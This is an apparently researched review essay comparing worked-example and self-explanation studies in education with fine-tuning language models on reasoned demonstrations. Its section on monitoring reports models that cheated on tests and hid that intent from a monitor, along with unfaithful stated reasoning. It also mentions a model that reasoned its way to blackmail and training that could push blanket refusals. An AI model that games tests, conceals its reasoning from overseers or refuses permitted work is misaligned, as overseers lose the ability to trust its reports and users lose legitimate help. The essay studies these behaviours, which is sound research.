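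Earlier work had found that rewording discourages people from explaining things to themselves, so the experiment may underestimate what students get from reading reasons when they are free to think about them. Rewording is still an apt comparison for models, because fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce an explanation word for word, which is more like rewording than explaining.

Hausmann and VanLehn also describe two older experiments with conflicting results. In one, by Brown and Kane, an experimenter told some children the rule that some animals avoid being eaten by looking like scary animals. Other children had to say why a furry caterpillar might want to look like a snake. Of those who worked it out, 85% could answer a similar question about new stories, compared with 45% of those who were told the rule. But the children who were told may not have been paying attention.

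In the other experiment, Lovett gave students problems about permutations and combinations. Those who studied a supplied explanation did better than those who had to explain a supplied solution, especially on problems unlike the ones they had studied. The supplied explanations were better than most of the students' own. Students who did produce the key ideas learned as much as those who read them, so learning depended on ending up with a good explanation, whoever had written it.

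### Why prompts sometimes reduce the benefit

Barbieri and colleagues found that worked examples had a smaller advantage over ordinary practice in studies that also prompted students to explain them. This result surprised people in mathematics education, and poor explanations may be one reason for it. Clerjuste and colleagues did not test prompts in the earlier version of the analysis, so there is no second result to compare it with.

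This does not necessarily contradict Bisra, because the two analyses compare different things. Bisra compares students who were prompted with students in the same experiment who were not. Barbieri and colleagues compare how much worked examples helped in experiments that used prompts with how much they helped in experiments that did not. The experiments with prompts may have differed in other ways. For instance, researchers who show students an incorrect solution often ask them to explain what is wrong with it. Incorrect examples also went with smaller benefits, so they may explain some of the reduction that appears to come from prompts.

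Study time could account for more of the difference. According to the University of Delaware, most of the studies that Barbieri and colleagues analysed took place in classrooms, where a lesson has a fixed length. If it takes four minutes to study an example and another four to explain it, a student gets through five examples in 40 minutes instead of ten. In a laboratory, a student who explains can often take longer. Bisra's averages fit this account, because prompts to explain helped less when both groups took equally long. But that difference wasn't statistically significant, and most studies didn't report the times. Bisra also cites an experiment in which primary-school children who explained their answers did little better than children who spent the same time on extra problems.

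The quality of the explanations may also matter. Learning and the Brain, a blog for teachers, reports that Barbieri's team suspects students were drawing on incorrect prior knowledge. A student who wrongly believes that probabilities in a sequence should be added can explain a worked example without correcting that belief. Other research on mathematics supports this. Prompts improved students' grasp of concepts more when researchers trained the students to explain or gave them partly completed explanations. In studies where researchers retested students a week to a month later, the average gain in conceptual knowledge had disappeared, but some of the gain in transfer remained.

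Schworm and Renkl let some students ask for the correct explanation when they got stuck. These students learned less than those who only had prompts. The researchers thought the students made less effort once they knew an explanation was available.

Bisra's analysis is better evidence on whether prompts to explain help, because it compares groups within experiments. The likely benefit with worked examples is modest, around a third of a standard deviation, and a teacher could easily lose it by using fewer examples or accepting bad explanations. Barbieri's result is a good reason not to add prompts to every mathematics worksheet, but it doesn't show that understanding the reasons is unimportant.

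### Explaining a mistake

Explanations seem to matter more when the example contains an error. *A framework for learning from erroneous examples and meta-analysis of empirical research* (Alemdag, Eichelmann and Narciss, 2025) combined 177 effect sizes from 42 papers that compared incorrect examples with correct ones or with problem-solving. The average effect size in favor of incorrect examples was only 0.136. The benefit was larger when students had to explain the error, or the materials explained it for them, than when there was no explanation.

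A supplied explanation can be useful when a worked example contains an error, probably because without one a student may not know which step is wrong, or may even learn to repeat it.

A developer who wants to use bad responses in fine-tuning has the same problem in a worse form, since the model learns to produce the kind of response it is trained on. One solution is to put the bad response in the prompt, where it doesn't count toward the loss, and train the model only on an explanation of the error. In the login case, the prompt could include the reply "Sure, I'll sign in as Ines", and the model would learn to explain that Ines hasn't necessarily approved the report just because the user has her password. Wang, Yue and Chen tested this on mathematics in *Critique Fine-Tuning* (2025) and found that models trained to criticise flawed solutions scored higher than models trained to imitate correct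 ones.

### Reading a reason, writing one and acting on it

It is hard to separate a student's reading of an explanation from their thinking about it, but a developer can choose whether a model reads an explanation or learns to write it. The model can use an explanation in the prompt to predict the response, but training doesn't reward it for producing that explanation. If the explanation is in the response, it counts toward the loss, so the model learns to write it. Neither arrangement guarantees that the model will act on the explanation, as shown by the models that cited the shipping charter and then chose the cheapest crew.

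An early method for getting a model to write its own explanations was STaR, short for Self-Taught Reasoner, which Zelikman, Wu and colleagues published in 2022. They started with a language model called GPT-J, a set of questions with known answers, and a handful of examples with written reasoning. Their method repeated these steps:

1. The model writes reasoning and an answer for every question.
2. The researchers keep the attempts that reach the right answer.
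3. For each question the model got wrong, they show it the right answer and ask it to write reasoning that leads there.
4. They fine-tune the original model on all the successful reasoning, and start again with the improved model.

The third step is very close to self-explanation, because the model sees a solution and must explain why it is right. On a test of common-sense questions, GPT-J scored 60.0% after fine-tuning on answers alone, 68.8% with STaR but without the third step, and 72.5% with it. A fine-tuned GPT-3, which is about 30 times larger, scored 73.0%.

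These results show that reasoning can be more useful in training than answers alone. But the researchers didn't compare STaR with fine-tuning on somebody else's good explanations, so we can't tell whether the model had to produce the reasoning itself. The method also keeps any reasoning that reaches the right answer, and a guess would do so a fifth of the time on the common-sense questions, which had five options each. The third step looks riskier still in ethics, because a model that practises writing reasons for whatever verdict it is given may get better at justifying any verdict, including bad ones.

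In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek later compared the two sources of reasoning by training two copies of a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. One copy wrote its own reasoning during reinforcement learning and solved 47% of the problems from a difficult mathematics competition. The other was fine-tuned on reasoning written by the much larger R1 model and solved 73%. As in Lovett's experiment, the learner gained more from good explanations by another source than from its own weaker ones. However, R1 itself had acquired much of its skill through reinforcement learning.

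### Explanations that point to the right feature

Mathematics problems have answers that a program can check. For judgment, the harder question is whether reasons can teach a model the intended principle when the examples fit several principles. The ship experiments left this open. Lampinen and colleagues provided some early evidence in *Tell me why!* (2022). They trained agents, simple AI systems that move around a simulated room, to pick the odd one out from a group of objects. It might be the only red object or the only one with a certain shape. Agents trained with rewards alone learned poorly, but those also trained to describe the objects or explain why a choice was right or wrong succeeded more than 90% of the time.

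The researchers then made the training ambiguous. The correct object now differed from the others in several ways at once, such as colour, shape and texture, so an agent could succeed by using any one of them. Agents tend to rely on whichever feature is easiest to detect. But when the explanations mentioned only shape, the agents learned to choose by shape, and they continued to do so in tests where the features indicated different objects.

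Supporters of reasoned demonstrations hope this will happen with the login request, where the pasted password and the missing approval occur together. The agents produced the explanations only as an extra task in training and didn't need them to choose in the test. Learning to predict the word for a shape presumably made them represent shapes more clearly, and the part of the network that chose objects could then use that information.

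The analogy is limited because the agents learned from scratch and received correct explanations from the simulation. A large language model can already tell whether someone has consented, so its difficulty may lie in using that information. Still, the experiment shows that an explanation can change what a system learns from the same ambiguous cases, even when the system doesn't produce the explanation itself.

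### A small model that learned to wait for the explanation

*From Classroom to Context Window* (Arif, 2026), a bachelor thesis at Leiden University, shows how the approach can go wrong. Arif tested worked examples on Pythia-410M, a very small language model, using the task of correcting grammatical errors in sentences written by English learners.

One version of the model trained on 19,892 pairs of faulty and corrected sentences. The other trained on the same pairs with an explanation between the two sentences. A program generated these explanations from existing labels. For instance, one learner wrote "It's difficult answer at the question". The explanation for that pair is that the correction adds "to" before "answer" to fix the verb form and removes an unnecessary "at".

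Arif measured precision (P), the share of the model's changes that were right, and recall (R), the share of the errors it corrected. The overall score gives more weight to precision, since a wrong correction can spoil a good sentence:

F₀.₅ = 1.25 × P × R / (0.25 × P + R)

These are the averages over ten training runs, as percentages:

| Training | Explanation supplied in the test | Precision | Recall | Overall score |
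|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections only | No | 34.7 | 22.5 | 31.3 |
| Corrections with explanations | No | 31.9 | 3.4 | 11.7 |
| Corrections with explanations | Yes | 66.4 | 56.7 | 64.2 |

The model trained with explanations did much worse than the other when it had to work without them. The few corrections it made were nearly as accurate as the other model's, but it missed almost every error. In a sample of ten sentences, it returned nine unchanged.

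The reason is fairly clear from the training format. The explanation specified which words to change, so the model never had to look for errors and only had to copy the sentence with those changes. Without an explanation, it had no changes to follow, so it copied the sentence as it was.

In the last row of the table, the explanations came from the official corrections, so they gave away many of the answers. The model may have learned to follow editing instructions and very little about grammar. The evidence therefore doesn't fully support Arif's conclusion that the model learned to correct grammar well but could show it only when the explanation was present. Arif could have tested this by giving the same explanations to the model trained only on corrections, or by testing both models with explanations that included the type of error but not the correction.

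The thesis also doesn't test reasoned demonstrations as Anthropic uses them, because Arif left the explanations out of the loss. The model learned to read them but not to write them, whereas Anthropic's example responses include the reasons, so the model has to produce them. Anthropic and OpenAI also avoid this kind of dependence by deleting their temporary prompts before training.

Arif suggests training the model to write an explanation before the correction, or including some examples without explanations. Either remedy might work. Hsieh, Li and colleagues had already succeeded with a related method in *Distilling Step-by-Step!* (2023). They trained small models on two separate tasks, answering a question and writing the reasoning behind the answer. The models then answered new questions better than models trained on answers alone, without writing any reasoning. Arif mistakenly describes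 that study as supplying the reasoning at the test. The mistake matters because the study shows that explanations used only in training can help.

So the thesis is good evidence for a narrow point. A model may never learn to make a decision if its training examples contain information that makes the decision easy but that it won't have in use. A developer could make this mistake with the login case by adding to each training prompt a note from a compliance officer saying whether Ines agreed. The model would learn to follow the note and might not act sensibly without one.

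The mistake can also be hard to spot. One check on new sentences included the explanations, and the model trained with explanations had a loss of 0.168, compared with 0.396 for the other model. That gap would normally mean that the first model had learned more, but here it may only reflect the explanations in the check. Developers should test a model in the format in which people will use it.

### Do the stated reasons drive the choice?

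Even if a model learns to write a good reason before each decision, the reason may have little to do with the decision. Turpin, Michael and colleagues demonstrated this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave models a few sample questions in which the right answer was always option A, then asked a new question. The models became more likely to choose A, even when it was wrong. The models' written reasoning gave plausible arguments for the wrong answers and almost never mentioned the pattern.

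Models trained to reason at length mentioned such influences more often, but not reliably. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Both models are old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. The method is still useful because it detects when a model's stated reasons leave out what changed its answer.

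A model that leaves an influence out of its reasoning may still rely on the rest. Lanham, Chen and colleagues tested this more directly in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They cut the reasoning short or inserted a mistake, let the model continue, and checked whether its answer changed. On some tasks the answer changed often, which means the model was relying on what it had written. On others it hardly ever changed, so the model would have given the same answer whatever it had written.

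A developer could apply this test to a model trained on reasoned demonstrations. In the login case, the model might write that Ines has not authorised the filing and then decline. The developer would change that sentence to say that her delegation form covers the report, then let the model continue. If the model now files the report, the written reason influences its decision. If it still declines, it may be reacting to the password, or it may have noticed that the edited sentence conflicts with the facts in the conversation. The developer could rule out the second explanation by also testing cases where the conversation doesn't show whether Ines authorised the filing.

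A reason written after the decision can't control the decision in this way, but learning to write such reasons may still change the model during training, as it did with Lampinen's agents.

### Whether training on reasoning makes it harder to monitor

Training a model's private reasoning to look good can hide its bad intentions, as Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025). A model they trained with rewards on programming tasks learned to cheat on the tests, and the cheating was often explicit in its reasoning. A second model given that reasoning caught much more of the cheating than one given only the actions.

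The researchers then used the second model's judgments in training, penalising reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat. This stopped some of the cheating at first. With more training, the model being trained kept cheating but no longer wrote about it, and the second model missed most of the cheating.

That experiment used penalties. Fine-tuning on examples of good reasoning works differently because it doesn't reward a model for finding wording that gets past a monitor. It could still teach the model to write reasoning that looks good by habit, regardless of how it then acts. There is less evidence about this, and it doesn't justify assuming that every model trained on reasoning traces becomes impossible to monitor.

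How much a model's written reasoning reveals about its decisions may depend on whether the model needs to write that reasoning down. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) found that models struggled to hide their intentions from a monitor when the task was too hard to do without written reasoning. A complicated act of sabotage might require such reasoning, but a model can decide to use Ines's login in a single step, whatever it writes beforehand. The reasoning is therefore probably least informative in the everyday ethical cases that developers put in their demonstrations.

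Anthropic's datasets avoid part of the problem because they leave the model's private reasoning alone, but training on answers can still change that reasoning. In *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2025), Drori, Marks and colleagues rewarded models only for how their final answers looked, and the private reasoning also became less revealing. One cause was that the same network writes both, so a habit learned in the answers can spread to the reasoning. A developer who trains on reasoned demonstrations can check for this by giving the model tasks on which it is known to cheat, before and after training, and measuring what share of the remaining cheating a monitor can catch from the reasoning.

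## When examples stop helping more capable learners

A beginner may need an explanation of why the second fraction in a probability problem has a denominator of four, but a student who has solved fifty such problems might learn more by skipping it. This effect, called expertise reversal, raises a doubt about training models on demonstrations that include reasoning. A current model can already explain why Ines's approval matters, so it may learn little from another example that explains it.

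### Trainees who outgrew their examples

The psychologist Slava Kalyuga and his colleagues ran experiments that followed the same people from beginner to skilled over several weeks of training. *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction* (Kalyuga, 2007) describes one with 17 trainees who were learning to write equations for relay circuits. Each equation shows which switches must be closed for current to flow. For example, if a lamp lights when switch A is closed together with B or C, the equation is A(B + C).

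Some trainees studied worked examples, while others designed circuits on a screen and then wrote equations for them. At first, the trainees who studied examples did better by 0.69 standard deviations. After intensive training, the trainees who designed circuits did better by 0.33 standard deviations.

Two related experiments, with 24 trainees each, compared worked examples with ordinary problem-solving. The table shows the benefit of worked examples in all three, with a minus sign where the other method did better:

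| Task | Worked examples compared with | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equations for circuits | Exploring circuits on a screen | 0.69 | −0.33 |
| Programs for circuits | Solving problems | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| Equations for circuits | Solving problems | −0.26 | −0.75 |

The advantage of worked examples shrank in every comparison as learners gained experience, but the examples went from better to worse only in the comparison with exploration. Kalyuga and colleagues concluded from their two problem-solving experiments that problem-solving works better than worked examples once learners have experience. That conclusion depends on the result in the last row, where the trainees already knew something about the task and the examples had no clear advantage at the start. The groups were also small, so the exact figures are unreliable.

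Kalyuga's main explanation is redundancy. Skilled trainees already have a schema for the problem. If they read an explanation, they have to check it against what they know, which uses working memory and adds nothing. In an experiment with wiring diagrams, written explanations helped beginners, but after training the same people found the diagrams easier to use without the text. Kalyuga expects the problem to be worst when learners can't ignore the extra material. Another possible cause he describes is that an expert's own way of thinking about a problem may conflict with the one in the lesson.

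Danielle McNamara and colleagues found a similar pattern in science reading but explained it differently. Readers who knew the subject well understood more from a text that left some connections unstated, and the researchers thought this was because these readers had to work them out. On this view, a full explanation hurts such readers mainly by letting them be passive, rather than by overloading them.

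The word "expert" also means less here than in ordinary use. Kalyuga applies it to anyone who is fluent at a specific kind of task, and says even a preschool child can be an expert at folding paper. In one study he reviews, primary-school children counted as beginners at reading a bus timetable and, two weeks later, as relative experts. By this standard, a model's wide reading in ethics doesn't make it an expert at running a company's filing system honestly. It could discuss consent fluently and still be a beginner at noticing, halfway through a long job, that it needs someone's consent.

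### The average over 60 studies

A 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod, summarised in Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All*, combined 176 effect sizes from 60 studies. The studies had 5,924 participants, according to The eLearning Coach, a website for course designers. Students who knew little about a subject learned more when teaching included a lot of support, by 0.505 standard deviations, while students who knew a lot learned more with little support, by 0.428.

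On average, support hinders more capable learners almost as much as it helps beginners. This reversal was weaker in languages and the humanities than in other subjects. It was strongest in higher education, and few studies covered primary schools.

These averages cover all kinds of support, not just worked examples. Teachers also can't tell from them when to take the examples away. Learning and the Brain points out that prior knowledge and support are both matters of degree, and that no exact line separates a beginner from an expert.

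### Law students

The most relevant exception comes from legal education. In *The worked example and expertise reversal effect in less structured tasks*, Nievelstein, van Gog and colleagues (2013) taught novice and advanced law students to reason about cases. Each student got worked examples, a description of the general steps to take, both, or no help.

Both novice and advanced students learned more from worked examples than from solving cases. The advanced students had significantly more prior knowledge, so on the usual account they should have gained less from the examples or even done worse. There was no evidence of such a reversal, and because the advanced students benefited, the result is more informative than a failure to find harm.

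Nievelstein and colleagues had suspected that examples would stay useful longer in law because less structured tasks take longer to master. If that is the whole explanation, the advanced students were still partly beginners and would eventually have outgrown the examples. An experiment on students can't show whether an experienced judge would also benefit from examples.

Legal examples may also contain information that skill can't replace. A lawyer has to learn from decided cases how the courts in their country weigh a tenant's hardship against a landlord's rights, because they can't deduce it, however well they reason.

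*The Effects of Question Prompts and Worked Examples* (2026), a study of science lessons in primary schools, reports contradictory evidence from earlier research on how prior knowledge affects learning from worked examples. One experiment it cites found that worked examples of mathematical argumentation helped most when students already knew more, while another, on complex problem-solving, found the opposite. Students who know more may be better at telling which details of an example matter, which would fit Renkl's observation that people can't learn to argue from a debate about lynxes if they can't follow it.

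In this respect, judgment seems closer to law than to algebra. Once a student has a schema for drawing balls from a box, a tenth example adds nothing, because the answer follows from the laws of probability. No comparable laws determine how to weigh a missed deadline against a signature that might mislead a regulator. An example shows how its author weighed the two, which even a very capable reader can't work out alone because it depends partly on what the author values.

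Some parts of judgment are more like algebra, though. Having someone's password is different from having their permission, and a model that reliably acts on this distinction doesn't need more examples of it. It might still need examples where two people with authority over the report disagree.

### Taking the steps away

A teacher can give a learner part of a worked solution. Renkl, Atkinson and Maier (2000), in *From Studying Examples to Solving Problems*, proposed removing the solution one step at a time, a method known as fading. One of their problems asks what a factory pays each month to run a furnace that draws 20 amps at 1,000 volts, if a kilowatt-hour costs 0.22 marks. Multiplying current by voltage gives a power of 20 kilowatts. Over the 720 hours in a 30-day month, the furnace uses 14,400 kilowatt-hours, which cost 3,168 marks.

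A German ninth-grade class learned with fading. Students saw all three steps of the first problem, two steps of the next and one step of the third, and they solved the fourth alone. A second class alternated complete examples with whole problems, so both classes had to work out six of the twelve steps themselves. On new problems of the same kind, the class with fading scored 79% and the other class 62%. On problems with a different structure, the scores were 36% and 21%, but with only 35 students that difference could be due to chance.

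One of the researchers taught both classes, so he knew which class was supposed to do better. A second experiment avoided this problem by randomly assigning 54 university students to two versions of a computer program. Fading again improved near transfer, apparently because students made fewer mistakes while learning.

The best pace for removing solution steps from worked examples depends on what the student already knows. In an experiment with engineering students that Kalyuga reviews, researchers removed steps either with every example or with every second one. Students who knew little about circuits did better with the slower pace by 1.30 standard deviations, and students who knew more did worse with it by 0.47. In *The Expertise Reversal Effect and Worked Examples in Tutored Problem Solving* (Salden, Aleven and colleagues, 2010), a tutoring program adjusted the pace to each student's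 understanding. In a laboratory and in a classroom, this worked better than a fixed schedule, which worked better than problem-solving without examples.

Fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning looks like fading, since the model first sees complete solutions and later has to find its own. Productive failure puts the attempt first. But the change from examples to problems is usually abrupt, because the model goes through all its demonstrations before it gets whole problems. Renkl and colleagues describe an experiment by Trafton and Reiser in which some students studied six examples in a row and then solved six problems, while others solved a matching problem after each example. The students who alternated took less time and solved new problems more accurately. The usual training order for models is closer to the one that worked less well for students, although a model may not have the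 same difficulty remembering the examples.

The feedback also differs, since students in both fading experiments saw the correct step after trying to supply it, while a model usually gets only a score.

Some researchers have tried something much closer to fading. In *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Xi, Chen and colleagues gave a model most of a correct solution and rewarded it for finishing correctly. They then moved the starting point back towards the beginning, until the model had to solve the whole problem. On eight reasoning tasks, a small Llama model trained this way scored about 4 points higher on average than one trained with ordinary rewards. Starting near the end of a solution probably lets the model succeed often enough to learn from the rewards.

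A developer could do the same with the login case. The model would first continue a response that already explains why Ines's approval matters and notes that the system has no record of it. Later it would get only the response's first sentence, and finally only the request. This might be harder than with the furnace, because ethical reasons don't come in a fixed order and a model can reach the right decision without some of them.

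### Whether early gains survive practice

If practice with rewards taught a model everything that earlier examples had taught it, the examples would be redundant by the end of training. The experiment in which Kutasov and colleagues put versions of a small Claude model through reinforcement learning for harmlessness offers some evidence on this. Before that stage, the four versions had received:

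1. general fine-tuning, mostly on ordinary tasks such as mathematics and coding
2. documents about Claude's constitution, then the same general fine-tuning
3. the documents, then high-quality examples of harmless behaviour
4. the documents, then examples in which the model answers questions about its values in line with the constitution

The researchers tested all four versions during reinforcement learning, using honeypot tests, questions about the constitution and a light version of their automated alignment assessment. The version with only general fine-tuning improved but didn't catch up with the others, so reinforcement learning didn't make the earlier training redundant.

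The experiment is weaker evidence about examples than about documents, because every version that got the high-quality examples also got the documents. A fifth version, with the examples alone, would have shown whether their benefit lasts without the documents. Practice improved the models' recall of facts about the constitution but not their scores on open-ended questions about values, and the researchers don't know why.

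Kutasov and colleagues don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its later training rewarded cheating. The effects of good early examples may therefore last through practice that supports them or is neutral, but a developer shouldn't expect them to last through practice that rewards the opposite behavior.

### Worked examples in the prompt

A developer can also put worked examples in the prompt. These change the model's answer but don't change its parameters, so the effect ends with the conversation. For mathematics, prompt examples have largely stopped working.

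Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, tested a range of open models on school word problems and on harder competition problems. They told every model to reason step by step and also gave some of them up to eight solved problems. On the word problems, the apparent benefit of examples disappeared for strong models once the researchers fixed their scoring program. The program had taken the last number in a response as the answer, and it often misread the format that models used when they had no examples. On the competition problems, examples mostly made two of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models slightly worse.

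Examples still helped older and weaker models, such as Llama 2 and the smallest Llama 3.2. This looks like the pattern in Kalyuga's trainees, who benefited less from examples as their ability grew.

The examples may have been too simple for strong models, so the researchers replaced them with solutions by two models that were more capable, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-Max. The strong models did better with these than with the ordinary examples, but seldom better than with no examples. The researchers then replaced half the words in the examples with "XXX", which in most cases made little difference. The strong models seem to have been ignoring the examples, which may have been harder for Kalyuga's trainees to do.

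The examples still showed the models what format to use. A capable model doesn't need an example to learn how to multiply, but it can't know how someone wants the answer written unless they say so or show it. This matters for teaching judgment, because the developer's main aim is often to show what it wants. In the earlier research on false refusals, two safety demonstrations in the prompt were enough to change how models treated harmless requests.

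In *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models*, Chakraborty, Wang and Jurgens (2025) tested prompts on 12 open models and four collections of moral cases. The prompts contained a framework for thinking but no worked examples. The most successful prompt, an instruction to reason from first principles, raised accuracy by an average of 7.3 percentage points over asking only for a verdict.

Chakraborty and colleagues report that smaller models benefited most, which would be another sign that guidance matters less as ability grows. Their results don't clearly support this, and elsewhere in the paper they write that larger models gained more. The table gives the average gain from the first-principles prompt, in percentage points, worked out from the accuracies they published for each model:

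| Collection of cases | Five small models (3 to 8 billion parameters) | Three large models (32 to 123 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Value Kaleidoscope | 8.0 | 0.7 |
| UniMoral | 6.1 | 5.5 |
| MoralCoT | 8.6 | 10.9 |
| ETHICS (duties) | 7.0 | 9.4 |

Small models gained much more than large ones on only one collection, where the large models already did well without help. On two others, the large models gained more. So guidance about moral reasoning didn't become redundant with size the way solved mathematics problems did, at least among these models. But these models are weak by current standards, and the best model in 2026 might gain nothing from such a prompt.

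### Training on another model's solutions

A model that ignores examples in its prompt may still learn from training on them. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 problems, each with long reasoning written by one of Google's Gemini models. Its score on a hard mathematics competition rose from 27% to 50%. The models that gained almost nothing from examples in the prompt belong to the same family. With so few examples, the training probably taught the model to reason longer and more carefully with what it already knew.

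A model being trained on an example can't skip the parts it has no use for, as it can when the example is in a prompt. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared fine-tuning on outside solutions with reinforcement learning. When both methods taught a new task equally well, fine-tuning did more damage to the model's other abilities. The damage depended on how far training had moved the model from the responses it would have given anyway. This is a good reason to prefer examples close to the model's own way of answering, like the ones Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for its own training.

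Solutions can also be too advanced for the learner. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) found that models with up to 3 billion parameters didn't reliably benefit from long reasoning or from the solutions of much larger models. They often learned more from shorter solutions or from those of smaller models, and mixing simple and advanced solutions worked better than using either kind alone. Teachers probably see something similar with beginners, who may not be able to follow a proof that skips the easy steps.

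This problem doesn't always occur. Chakraborty and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on moral reasoning written by models with 70 billion and 123 billion parameters, and its accuracy improved on all three collections of cases they used. They may have avoided the problem because explaining a verdict on an everyday situation takes much less reasoning than solving a competition problem. But they didn't train a copy of the model on the verdicts alone, so the improvement may not have come from the reasoning.

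Even beginning students can learn more from an expert's example than from a more advanced student's. In *Example-based learning*, Boekhout, van Gog and colleagues (2010) gave 134 physiotherapy students examples that recorded how either an expert or a third-year student had actually interviewed a patient. Both first-year and second-year students did better on a new case after studying the expert, although the researchers had expected the better choice to depend on how advanced the learner was.

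### Knowing the right answer without acting on it

Examples might stop helping because they are redundant, they conflict with better methods the learner already has, or the teacher is weaker than the learner. Each of these problems would affect the training of a model's values differently.

Redundancy is the least worrying problem. Fine-tuning on words that a model already predicts with confidence hardly changes it, so a redundant example mostly wastes computing time. But an example about values can still help a model that already knows the right answer. Sonnet 4, for instance, improved after training on advice it could already write when given the constitution.

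A developer should judge whether another example is redundant by what the model does. A good essay on consent isn't enough to show that the model has learned the lesson. But if it already submits Ines's report in a simulated filing system only when she has delegated the task, another login example probably won't add much.

Conflict between the model's method and the one in the examples is more serious, because it is hard to tell which is better. In mathematics, a developer can check which method gets more answers right. In ethics, the developer sometimes intends the conflict, as when a model has reasoned its way to blackmail and the developer wants to replace that reasoning. But the same training can replace good judgment with a cruder rule. Suppose a model already checks for a delegation form, but is fine-tuned on examples in which the model always refuses as soon as a password appears.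 The training would push it towards refusing. Testing the model on paired cases before and after training would reveal this.

How much a teacher's weakness matters depends on what it is weak at. A less capable teacher with better habits could be the right choice for a learner that already reasons well but acts badly. Similarly, Anthropic preferred Sonnet 4 to the more capable Opus 4 for writing its advice examples.

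Some evidence suggests that a strong model can do better than its teacher. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4 on answers from a much weaker model, about as capable as GPT-2. GPT-4 made fewer mistakes than its teacher, presumably because it could already recognise many of the right answers and the training only had to show it what the task was. When the training also encouraged it to trust its own confident answers, it performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on language tasks. It recovered much less of its ability when it had to predict which of two chatbot responses people would prefer. That task is closer to judgment than the others, which is a reason not to rely on a strong model to correct its teacher's values.

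A weak teacher can also pass on its own limits. Suppose the delegation form is a poor scan that the model writing the examples can't read. It might reasonably reply, "I can't confirm that Ines delegated this, so I'll ask her manager." A stronger model that can read the form would learn from this example to say it can't confirm something it can see. Kutasov and colleagues have used their methods on every Claude model since Opus 4.5 and report improvements, but they have no systematic evidence on how well the methods work as models become more capable. To avoid the problem with the scan, a developer could have the stronger model write the response, with the constitution in its prompt, and use the weaker one only to check that the response doesn't break the principles.
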